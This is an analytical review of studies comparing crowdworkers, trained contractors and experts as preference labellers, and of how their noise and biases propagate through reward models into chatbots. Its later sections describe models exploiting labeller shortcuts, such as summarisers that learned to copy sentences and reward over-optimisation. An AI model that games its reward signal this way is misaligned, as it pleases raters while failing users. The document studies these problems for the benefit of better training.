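The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not, so most disagreements were about whether either answer was better. When Yan and colleagues set aside ties, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. These add up to less than 100%, so the pairs counted must still include some that one group called equal. Agreement works out to about 92% on pairs where both groups picked a winner.

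Yan and colleagues call the in-house group experts, though what set its members apart was training in labelling. They also give no rate for agreement within either group. If two in-house labellers also gave the same verdict on about 70% of pairs, the training made no visible difference. On a set of 85 examples weighted towards disagreements, GPT-4's verdicts matched the in-house group's more often than the public's (64% to 44%). That is weak evidence that the in-house labels were better, because an AI model's verdicts can reflect one group's tastes just as easily as a person's can.

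### Experts and lay raters on emotional support

Two studies of emotional support compare lay raters with people who have professional knowledge. In both, raters scored single replies or conversations rather than choosing between two answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, took 200 conversations in which one party described a personal problem and a person replied. Three communication scholars, all co-authors, rated the replies on 21 questions, such as whether the reply validated the speaker's emotions or gave practical advice. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowd's ratings and the experts' median rating. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions,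 which random error alone would be unlikely to produce.

The experts agreed most on things a reader can point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings. Even on practical advice, the crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.34.

On one of the four sets of conversations, the crowdworkers came from Upwork and had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice labels. Kumar and colleagues argue that training did not close the gap with the experts, because these workers' kappa with the experts was 0.51 on whether a reply explored the person's experience, against 0.76 among the experts. On the other two questions in that set, the workers matched the experts' median rating better than the experts typically matched one another, at 0.70 against 0.53 on one and 0.37 against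 0.29 on the other. Matching the median of three people is easier than matching one person, so these results don't show that the workers were as good as the experts, but the training may have helped more than the overall result suggests.

The deeper difficulty is using the experts' ratings as the standard. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of nine questions, their ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts', with a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the crowd and the support-seekers were being polite, and they may be right. But a company that wants to know whether its users feel heard would have reason to prefer the crowd's ratings, even if they don't match the experts'.

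In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts. Raters scored how much each reply soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the poster's own account of causes and blame. Two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies, and 94 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, rated a pool of 90 replies that included those 60.

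| What the rater had to judge | Two clinical raters (weighted kappa) | Lay raters (ICC) | Lay average with clinical average (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The first two columns use different statistics, but that probably explains little of the gap, because kappa with quadratic weights and this type of ICC give similar values when the same two people rate many items. The set-up may explain more, since each clinical rater rated all 60 replies and had time to get used to the scheme, while each lay rater saw three replies to one post.

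An ICC of 0.29 for one rater doesn't make the ratings useless. If the disagreement is noise, the ICC for the average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging three raters' scores would raise reliability from 0.29 to 0.55. For endorsement, it would raise reliability from 0.08 to only 0.21, and passing 0.5 would take about a dozen raters. Averages of about three lay ratings tracked the clinical average reasonably well (last column of the table), which suggests that much of the lay disagreement was noise.

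Averaging did not remove all of the difference. Chi and colleagues also asked whether each behaviour was present at all. A majority of lay raters noticed endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both clinical raters had marked it, and wrongly reported it in 14% of the cases where both had marked none, so the lay raters leaned towards missing it. Because the sample was small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The clinical raters themselves did not agree well on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 that could plausibly be as low as 0.04.

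### Rating one answer or comparing two

Developers have generally preferred comparisons to ratings, on the theory that it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this by having the same people do both. The 720 pairs of replies came from Anthropic's published data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 labellers were students on a graduate computer science course who had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". They rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, saw the pairs in a new order and chose the better reply or neither. Two students judged each item.

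Direct comparisons were about as consistent as ratings. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred a preference from each student's ratings of two replies, two students had the same preference 54% of the time (kappa 0.38), against 59% (kappa 0.40) when students compared the replies directly. On the finer question of how good each reply was, or how much better one was than the other, ratings were slightly more consistent, at 0.48 against 0.43. The raw agreement rates are lower than OpenAI's 72%, but they count "neither" as a third option, and about a fifth of the direct choices were ties.

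The study also measured how often people agreed with themselves, which is rarely measured. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. This raw agreement was about the same as that between two different students using a single format. Outright reversals were less common, and self-agreement was 88% when a tie in either judgement counted as a match. The two judgements differed in question as well as day, so these figures don't measure consistency alone. A student who gives both replies a 4, for example, may still slightly prefer one when comparing them side by side.

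Ratings and comparisons also produced disagreement over different items. The two students split widely on about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons, but the two sets of contested items overlapped by only about a quarter. An employer who discards contested items as inherently ambiguous may therefore be discarding many that were difficult only because of the question format. Pooling the labels from both formats raised Krippendorff's alpha only slightly, from 0.44 for comparisons alone to 0.45.

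The result weakens the consistency argument for comparisons, though it comes from students who were given vague instructions. Comparisons still have one practical advantage, because a labeller's general generosity cancels out when the same person judges both answers.

### Inconsistent raters and judgements of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some labels express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the people giving them have no opinion. Other people have relevant views but form a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording it can change their answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference.

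To check how consistent labellers are with themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The ratings were of chatbot replies in PRISM and of how harmful prompts were in PluriHarms. Ratings differed by 15 points or more, which the study counted as inconsistent, in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

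They also calculated an inconsistency rate for each person. The median was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, from which they conclude that inconsistency is normal rather than the fault of a few bad raters. The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless people with many similar pairs were far more consistent than people with few. Many of the individual rates are probably based on only a few pairs.

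In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and reply from the same model. One person rated a chatbot's answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

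These cases do not show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The sorting also depended on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency over generic content such as greetings was a non-attitude, but generic content was one of their signs of a non-attitude.

The PluriHarms analysis tested how wording affects ratings, using seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning, while in the other four one prompt was clearly worse. On the equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. On the other four pairs, 8% of judgements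 rated the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points. Across all seven pairs, 36% of scores differed by more than 15 points, but that includes pairs where a difference was justified, so the 29% on the equivalent pairs is a fairer estimate of inconsistency.

Inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median for consistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

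Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness and that ordinary models of noise will not capture it. Random error might be a simpler explanation. Suppose careful raters average 75 on a 100-point scale for a set of mostly harmful prompts, and a second group answers at random half the time. Random answers average 50, so the second group's mean is 62.5, or 12.5 points lower, even though nobody in it is lenient. A rater who gives nearly everything 95 also has little room to be inconsistent. Random error can therefore shift an average when a scale has limits and most items sit near one of them. The employer still gets labels that are too lenient, but the remedy might be more attentive raters rather than a new theory of preferences.

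Ghafouri and colleagues reply to a version of this objection. They say the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain. Inconsistency need not account for all the flipped verdicts (18.6%), because removing people at random would also overturn some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve if developers dropped or down-weighted the inconsistent raters.

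All of these differences are within a pool of raters. The analysis did not compare the raters with trained contractors on the same items, so it does not show that crowdworkers are less consistent than contractors or more tolerant of harmful content. Contractors might contradict themselves just as often, and high agreement among them would not rule this out if they had all learned the same rule for doubtful cases.

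An employer could not have spotted the inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, political, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency between raters. Finding them requires giving people some items twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeats would be useful.

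## What crowdworkers and trained or expert labellers reward differently

Asking labellers the same question twice can reveal noise but not a consistent bias. To find a bias, researchers need answers that differ in a known way, such as two versions of a text with different facts or tone. Few researchers have shown such answers to more than one pool of labellers.

Many biases probably start as shortcuts, because checking a fact can take minutes, while length, tone and spelling are visible at once. OpenAI's 2019 labellers seem to have checked summaries for copied sentences, and crowdworkers who judge translations tend to favour literal ones, which are easier to compare with the original. Experts take shortcuts too, and their training can give them preferences that other readers don't share.

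### Factual errors

Wu and Aji (2023) made the most direct comparison of two pools of labellers in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge. One version was correct, and the others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Each of these six versions was written in about 100 words and in about 50. For example, the answer with major errors on how to cope with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji then read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had left out the mistakes.

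Wu and Aji paired 12 kinds of answer in all 66 possible ways for each of 40 questions and showed each pair in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers with long records of approved work judged all of them, about 14 each. They had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. A second group of 20 people judged 200 of the same comparisons under the same instructions. Wu and Aji call this group experts, but its members qualified by holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had no special knowledge of the subjects, so "graduates" describes them better.

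The Elo scores below start from 1,000.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Graduates, long | Graduates, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
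| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd barely penalised false statements. By the Elo formula, the crowd would prefer a long correct answer to a long one with major errors 59% of the time, and the graduates would do so 83% of the time, if a tie counts as half a win. The crowd preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one (Elo ratings of 1025 and 970), while the graduates clearly preferred the short correct one (1029 to 892).

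The crowd was probably noisier than the graduates, but it also gave facts less weight relative to length and spelling. Halving an answer's length lowered its score by an average of 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the graduates, so the crowd's penalty was about 60% as large. Major factual errors lowered the score by 50 points with the crowd and 234 with the graduates, so the crowd's penalty was only about 20% as large. Spelling mistakes had about the same effect in both pools (40 and 34 points). Careless clicking can't fully explain these differences, because it would shrink every gap in the table by roughly the same proportion.

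The graduates' scores are rough, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, against 880 of the crowd's. Chance could easily move a graduate score by 50 points, but a crowd score by only about 12. Wu and Aji defend the small sample by citing the US Chess Federation, which considers 25 games enough to assess a player. The difference over major errors is larger than this uncertainty, but the spelling scores are too imprecise to show which pool penalised spelling mistakes more. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison. If the crowdworkers clicked soon after the 20 seconds were up, the difference may have more to do with time than with education.

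When the two pools judged the same comparisons, their choices had a kappa of only 0.08. They still ranked the 12 kinds of answer in a fairly similar order (the scores in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.83), so much of the disagreement may have been noise on close pairs rather than a difference in what they wanted. Wu and Aji give no agreement rate within either pool, so two graduates might not have agreed with each other much better.

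In a further test, labellers judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but the crowd still missed errors. On accuracy alone, it gave short answers with several major errors 955 points and short correct ones 963. Wu and Aji headed this part of the paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", but the results support only a narrower warning that lightly supervised crowdworkers can't be relied on to notice false statements. Nobody trained these workers to check facts or paid them for the extra time, so the study can't show whether training or extra pay would have improved their judgements.

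In its 2022 project, Anthropic noticed that crowdworkers preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. This observation covers only one pool of workers, and Anthropic had no trained pool judging the same replies for comparison.

### Confident tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and labellers seem to do the same. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions, some to respond authoritatively or cautiously and others to use simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in total.

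Three separate groups of crowdworkers from Prolific judged the responses. One marked specific errors, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The three researchers also marked errors in a sample of 300 responses to estimate the true error rates.

The crowd missed factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt's material that the researchers caught, missing more of them in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. The crowd reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noted that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They also excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses.

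Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). A confident tone could be raising the rating, but good answers may also sound more confident. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, the researchers found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other type of error. Factual errors lowered it much less. A single preference label may therefore not reflect a factual error, even one the labeller would report if asked.

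This study directly compares a crowd with researchers, but the researchers were testing their own theory and acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The study also included no trained contractors. People who had practised checking claims might be less easily swayed by tone, or they might be swayed by it more consistently.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers look more thorough and often are. Wu and Aji report that all their judges favoured longer answers and that the graduates did so least, measured by how often each group chose the longer text. The Elo scores seem to show the opposite, since the graduates penalised short answers more heavily. When labellers judged helpfulness alone, a long correct answer scored 229 Elo points higher than a short correct one among the graduates and 62 points higher among the crowdworkers.

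Both results can be true. The graduates declared more ties and more often rejected long answers that were false, which would reduce the share of longer answers they chose. When both answers were correct, they still valued the extra detail. So which pool has the stronger length bias depends on whether one counts choices across all pairs or only across pairs of equally accurate answers.

It's also unclear how much of this preference for longer answers is a bias. A 100-word answer can contain more useful information than a 50-word one, and Wu and Aji note that their criteria included the level of detail. A better test would lengthen an answer without adding information and see which pool still preferred the longer version.

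Headings, bullet points and bold text could have a similar effect, because they make an answer look organised before anyone has read it. But there seems to be no published comparison of how strongly different pools of labellers respond to them. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a response broke a formatting or length requirement in the prompt, which measures how well the response followed instructions rather than whether labellers like the formatting.

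### The order of the answers

Labellers may favour the first answer because they like it and only skim the second, or favour the second because they have just read it and remember it better. Wu and Aji compared crowdworkers and graduates for this order bias, but contradict themselves about the crowdworkers. They describe them as almost unbiased in the introduction, but report a distinct preference for the first answer in the analysis. In both sections, the graduates lean towards the second.

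The crowdworkers judged every pair in both orders, so a preference for one position would largely cancel out in their scores. The graduates saw under 4% of the comparisons and can have seen few pairs in both orders, so their preference for the second answer probably added noise.

Random ordering has the same effect in ordinary data collection. If a labeller picks the first answer regardless of its content in one out of ten comparisons, each model benefits about equally often. This bias matters much more if an employer always shows the new model's answer in the same place.

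### One impression for every criterion

Labellers who dislike an answer may find faults in it that aren't there. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which can also lead labellers to miss real faults in an answer that made a good first impression.

Hosking and colleagues tested this on crowdworkers only, by pairing some responses with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so they should have called the misplaced responses irrelevant but no less factual. But they reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in those responses.

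*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two pools of labellers using SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 news summaries. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three people with a background in summarisation research had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences fitted together), consistency (whether the summary matched the article), fluency (whether each sentence was well formed) and relevance (whether the summary kept the important content).

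In Haldar and colleagues' data, the crowd distinguished less between the four criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance) than the experts did. They took each pool's median rating and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the ratings on two criteria matched. Across the six pairs of criteria, alpha averaged 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The crowd's figure was between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair. The experts' ratings matched about as closely for coherence and relevance (0.52) and for consistency and fluency (0.43), but not for the other pairs.

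The crowd's ratings did not match the experts' either. Alpha between the pools was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. Alpha also falls when two pools use different parts of the scale, so the negative figures don't necessarily mean that the crowd liked the summaries the experts disliked. If one pool gave every summary a 5 and the other gave every summary a 4, alpha would be about −1, even though neither pool rated any summary above another. Something like this probably happened with fluency. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of summaries, while the crowd's most common rating was 4 on every criterion.

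The same property of alpha may exaggerate how well the experts separated the criteria, since they gave nearly everything top marks for fluency but not for coherence. The experts could also correct their ratings in a second round, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers had no second round and their alpha was 0.49, so the experts at first agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did. The evidence that crowdworkers merge criteria is fairly good, but some of the experts' advantage may come from the second round.

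The graduates in Wu and Aji's study showed a halo effect. When they judged language alone, they gave long answers with major factual errors 1010 points and correct ones 1109, although neither kind contained deliberate language mistakes. This gap could be partly chance. The crowdworkers gave the two kinds nearly the same scores (1023 and 1036), perhaps because they hadn't noticed the errors and so couldn't mark the language down for them.

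### Biases that training and expertise can add

Instructions can tell labellers to ignore something that matters. In 2023 Bloomberg reported on contractors who judged answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidance that told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in the training documents asked contractors to judge Bard's advice on doses of the blood pressure drug Lisinopril.

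A contractor who follows this guidance exactly could approve a plausible but wrong dose, and agreement rates wouldn't reveal the error if colleagues did the same. Google told Fortune (2023) that its testing and feedback processes emphasise factuality and that it doesn't rely on raters alone. Neither article measures label accuracy, so the effect on it is an inference. The *BeaverTails* rule that classed a false account of 6 January 2021 as safe could have a similar result, since an untrained labeller might well have objected to the falsehood.

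Screening and feedback can also pass researchers' tastes on to labellers. When a study uses researchers as its experts, their disagreements with the crowd may reflect their own preferences rather than the crowd's mistakes. The problem is smaller for factual errors, which anyone can check against a source, than for ratings of overall quality.

Professionals also have conventions about what a good answer contains. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied chatbots' advice to people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. The researchers, some of whom work directly with survivors, drew on guidance from support organisations to judge the accuracy, completeness and safety of 268 answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They found fault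 with 86% of them.

The team then recruited 114 survivors through Prolific to rate 180 answers on how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings for the 22 answers that the experts considered faultless did not differ significantly from those for the rest. Each answer had only three or four ratings, so the faultless group had roughly 70, and a modest difference could have gone undetected.

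The contrast is sharper for Aimee, as the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots, against 54% for GPT-4o. But survivors gave Aimee the highest average confidence rating, 2.35 out of 3, although its lead over GPT-4o and Claude was not statistically significant. A company that collected only the survivors' ratings would not have learned that the experts considered most of Aimee's answers unsafe.

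However, the two groups were answering different questions. Prakash and colleagues had only the survivors judge practicality, because they thought this required experience of such abuse. The survivors also considered danger. In their comments, they mentioned the fear of provoking the abuser 72 times, and this was also one of the experts' main concerns.

The experts and survivors differed more clearly over how much an answer should include. The experts recorded 49 cases in which an answer failed to mention that spyware can survive a factory reset, and 47 in which it failed to suggest using financial apps to check whether someone had tampered with the phone. But survivors complained 71 times in their comments that answers were overwhelming. More than half of these complaints were about Ruth, one of whose replies was 692 words long. Training on these experts' labels would probably make a model's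 answers longer, while training on the survivors' labels might make them shorter. Both preferences are reasonable, but a frightened person may stop reading a long answer before reaching a warning.

Crowdworkers and experts can also disagree because they define a quality differently. Crowdworkers rated replies as more empathic than communication scholars did. Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because the crowdworkers gave the writer credit for good intentions, while the scholars applied theoretical definitions to the words.

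### Labellers who use AI

Some labellers pass their work to a language model, so their labels reflect the model's preferences. In the newest measurement of this among crowdworkers, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two websites in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied text out of the survey and pasted outside text into it, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

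This method flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. With such small samples, the true rates could be about 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 92% on Mechanical Turk. Nobody could confirm which answers a model had written. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. The gap is still far too large to be chance, and "crowdworker" covers very different conditions on the two sites.

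It would be harder to catch someone using AI for preference labels than for written answers. A labeller can copy two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on its choice without pasting anything back. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether the people they flagged had used AI for the multiple-choice questions. On a simple comprehension question that three commercial chatbots answered correctly, only 67% of the flagged participants were right, against 91% of the others. Some of the flagged participants were probably using AI for the writing and clicking carelessly on the rest.

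*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 said they had noticed model-written responses. This counts researchers, so it doesn't show how many workers use AI. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Of these, only speed can be checked for preference labels, because they contain no writing.

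Contractors use AI as well. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors were fired for it. According to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026), they had used AI to complete evaluation tasks, although internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. Neither report gives a rate, and the number of dismissals depends on how hard an employer looks for AI use, so we can't tell from these cases whether contractors use AI more or less than crowdworkers do.

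A project with "expert" in its name can still receive poor work. Futurism describes a Scale AI programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's models. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, spam flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and text generated by GPT models.

Using AI doesn't necessarily make every label worse, since a current model would probably catch more factual errors than the crowd in Wu and Aji's study did. But in that study, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096). Models can also agree with each other far more than people do. GPT-4 and Claude-1, another model from 2023, had a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.08 between the crowd and the graduates.

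This makes AI use hard to spot from agreement rates. Suppose two labellers in a pool normally agree 73% of the time, and 80% of the pool starts using the same chatbot. If the chatbot always gives the same verdict on a pair and agrees with people 73% of the time, the pool's agreement rate becomes

0.8² × 1 + (1 − 0.8²) × 0.73 = 0.90

Labellers who use the chatbot would agree with a random colleague about 95% of the time, compared with 73% for those who still read the answers themselves. An employer who dropped the labellers with the lowest agreement would therefore mostly drop those who read the answers.

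## How labelling noise and bias pass into trained models

Labellers' mistakes affect a chatbot through the reward model. Random mistakes mainly narrow the gap between the scores it gives to better and worse answers. If labellers share a preference for some feature of an answer, the reward model learns to score answers with that feature higher, and the chatbot learns to produce more of it.

### Random mistakes

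Let p be the share of careful labellers who would prefer answer A to answer B, and let e be the chance that a label comes out reversed, through a misclick or a wrong guess. A label for A arises when someone prefers A and the label is right, or when someone prefers B and the label is reversed. The recorded preference is therefore

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Random reversals pull every preference towards 50%, but never past it as long as e is below one half. If most people prefer A to B, most labels will still favour A, but by a smaller margin. For the hurried pool in the first section, whose members clicked at random on a fifth of the comparisons, e was 10%.

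The table shows the recorded preference and, in brackets, the lead in reward-model score that corresponds to it.

| True preference | 10% of labels reversed | 25% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41 points) | 58% (0.32) | 55% (0.20) |
| 80% (1.39 points) | 74% (1.05) | 65% (0.62) |
| 95% (2.94 points) | 86% (1.82) | 72.5% (0.97) |

Label noise shrinks large leads the most. If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the recorded preference for a response can't exceed 75%, which limits its lead to 1.10 points.

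Noise also increases the number of labels a developer needs. Chance error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap that has shrunk to 1 − 2e of its original size takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are reversed and four times as many when 25% are. The agreement rates discussed earlier gave rough estimates of 16% reversed for OpenAI's researchers in 2020 and 31% for Anthropic's crowdworkers. If all of those errors were random, a developer would need about three labels at the higher rate to match one at the lower rate.

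With enough labels, noise does little lasting harm. In theory, the policy that best satisfies the training formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a developer can compensate by choosing a smaller β.

Real projects have a limited number of labels, so the reward model's scores contain errors of their own. Training then favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as good answers. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises quality by 1.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for an error-free score. Half of the gain in score comes from scoring error. In this example, average quality keeps rising as more answers are sampled.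 For quality to fall, as it does in over-optimisation, the errors must be worse among unusual answers. That is plausible, because the reward model has seen few labels for such answers.

### When some comparisons are noisier than others

Labelling errors are sure to preserve the ranking of answers only if the error rate is the same for every comparison. It probably varies, because labellers can judge tone far more easily than facts.

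Suppose careful labellers choose a correct answer over a false one 80% of the time when both have the same tone, and a friendly answer over a curt one 65% of the time when both are equally accurate. In log-odds, correctness is then worth 1.39 points and friendliness 0.62. If the reward model simply adds these, it scores a curt but correct answer 0.77 points higher than a friendly but false one.

Now suppose that labellers guess on 70% of the accuracy comparisons, reversing 35% of all accuracy labels, but reverse only 2% of the tone labels. The recorded preferences become 59% for accuracy and 64% for tone, and the leads become 0.36 and 0.59. The friendly false answer now scores higher by 0.23 points.

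Nobody in this pool prefers friendly falsehoods, and most labels are right on both kinds of comparison. The order changed because noise weakened one preference much more than the other. Asking these labellers what they valued would not reveal the problem. Something similar may explain why the crowd in Wu and Aji's study penalised spelling mistakes almost as much as major factual errors.

### How training amplifies a bias

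If a pool of labellers is biased, the reward model's scores will be biased too, and more labels from the same pool will not remove the bias. For example, if labellers choose a summary with copied sentences over an equally good paraphrased one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the copied one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points.

Training can greatly amplify this mild preference. Under the optimal policy, the bonus multiplies the odds of copying by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the odds rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that copied in 5% of its summaries would then copy in 75%. At β = 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the share would exceed 99%. Developers usually stop training well before a policy gets that far, but each further step moves it in that direction.

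Training multiplies the starting model's existing odds of producing each response, so a habit that the model almost never shows will spread more slowly than one it shows occasionally.

### The summarisers that learned to copy

A well-known example is OpenAI's 2019 project, in which freelancers hired through Scale AI compared summaries. Ziegler and colleagues trained models on 60,000 of these comparisons and called the results "smart copiers" because they mostly copied whole sentences from the source, although nothing in their design required it. A second version, first trained on human-written summaries, copied much less.

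| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied, without practice | 71% | 98% |
| Whole sentences copied, with practice | 6% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, without practice | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, with practice | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Labellers preferred the version without practice | 80% | 74% |

The accuracy figures, which come from the researchers' own reading, suggest that careful labellers could have had good reason to prefer the model that copied. The instructions required labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Training would then have reinforced copying because it was the easiest way to be accurate.

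Ziegler and colleagues thought this could not fully explain the result, because the labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, 97% and 89% of the time. The researchers concluded that the labellers were not judging the kind of quality the researchers had in mind, and that some were probably checking for copied sentences because this was quick.

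A later result weakens that conclusion for news but not for Reddit. In the 2020 project, the trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and when Stiennon and colleagues checked the comparisons themselves, they generally agreed. News reports tend to put the main points first, so this preference may be good judgement. On Reddit posts, however, the trained labellers rated simple copying poorly. This fits the suspicion that the 2019 labellers were taking a shortcut, although the material was not identical because the 2020 team had filtered the posts and their summaries.

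Ziegler and colleagues could not establish how much the reward model had learned beyond rewarding copying. The trained model sensibly skipped greetings such as "hi" at the start of a post, but so did the model it was trained from. They didn't train a second model on labels from another pool of labellers, or from people told to penalise copying. Either experiment would have helped to separate the labellers' shortcut from the real advantage of copying.

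The final judges came from the same pool of labellers as the training labels, so the problem could not show up in the win rates. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a model can please its labellers even when they aren't judging what the developer cares about.

A reward model can have a bias that its labellers did not have, or had more weakly. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small improvements to summaries. Other people preferred the improved versions 84% of the time, and the reward model preferred them 83% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76% and 63%. Longer summaries usually cover more of a post, so the reward model may have learned to treat length as a sign of coverage even where the extra words added nothing.

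### Over-optimisation with human and simulated labellers

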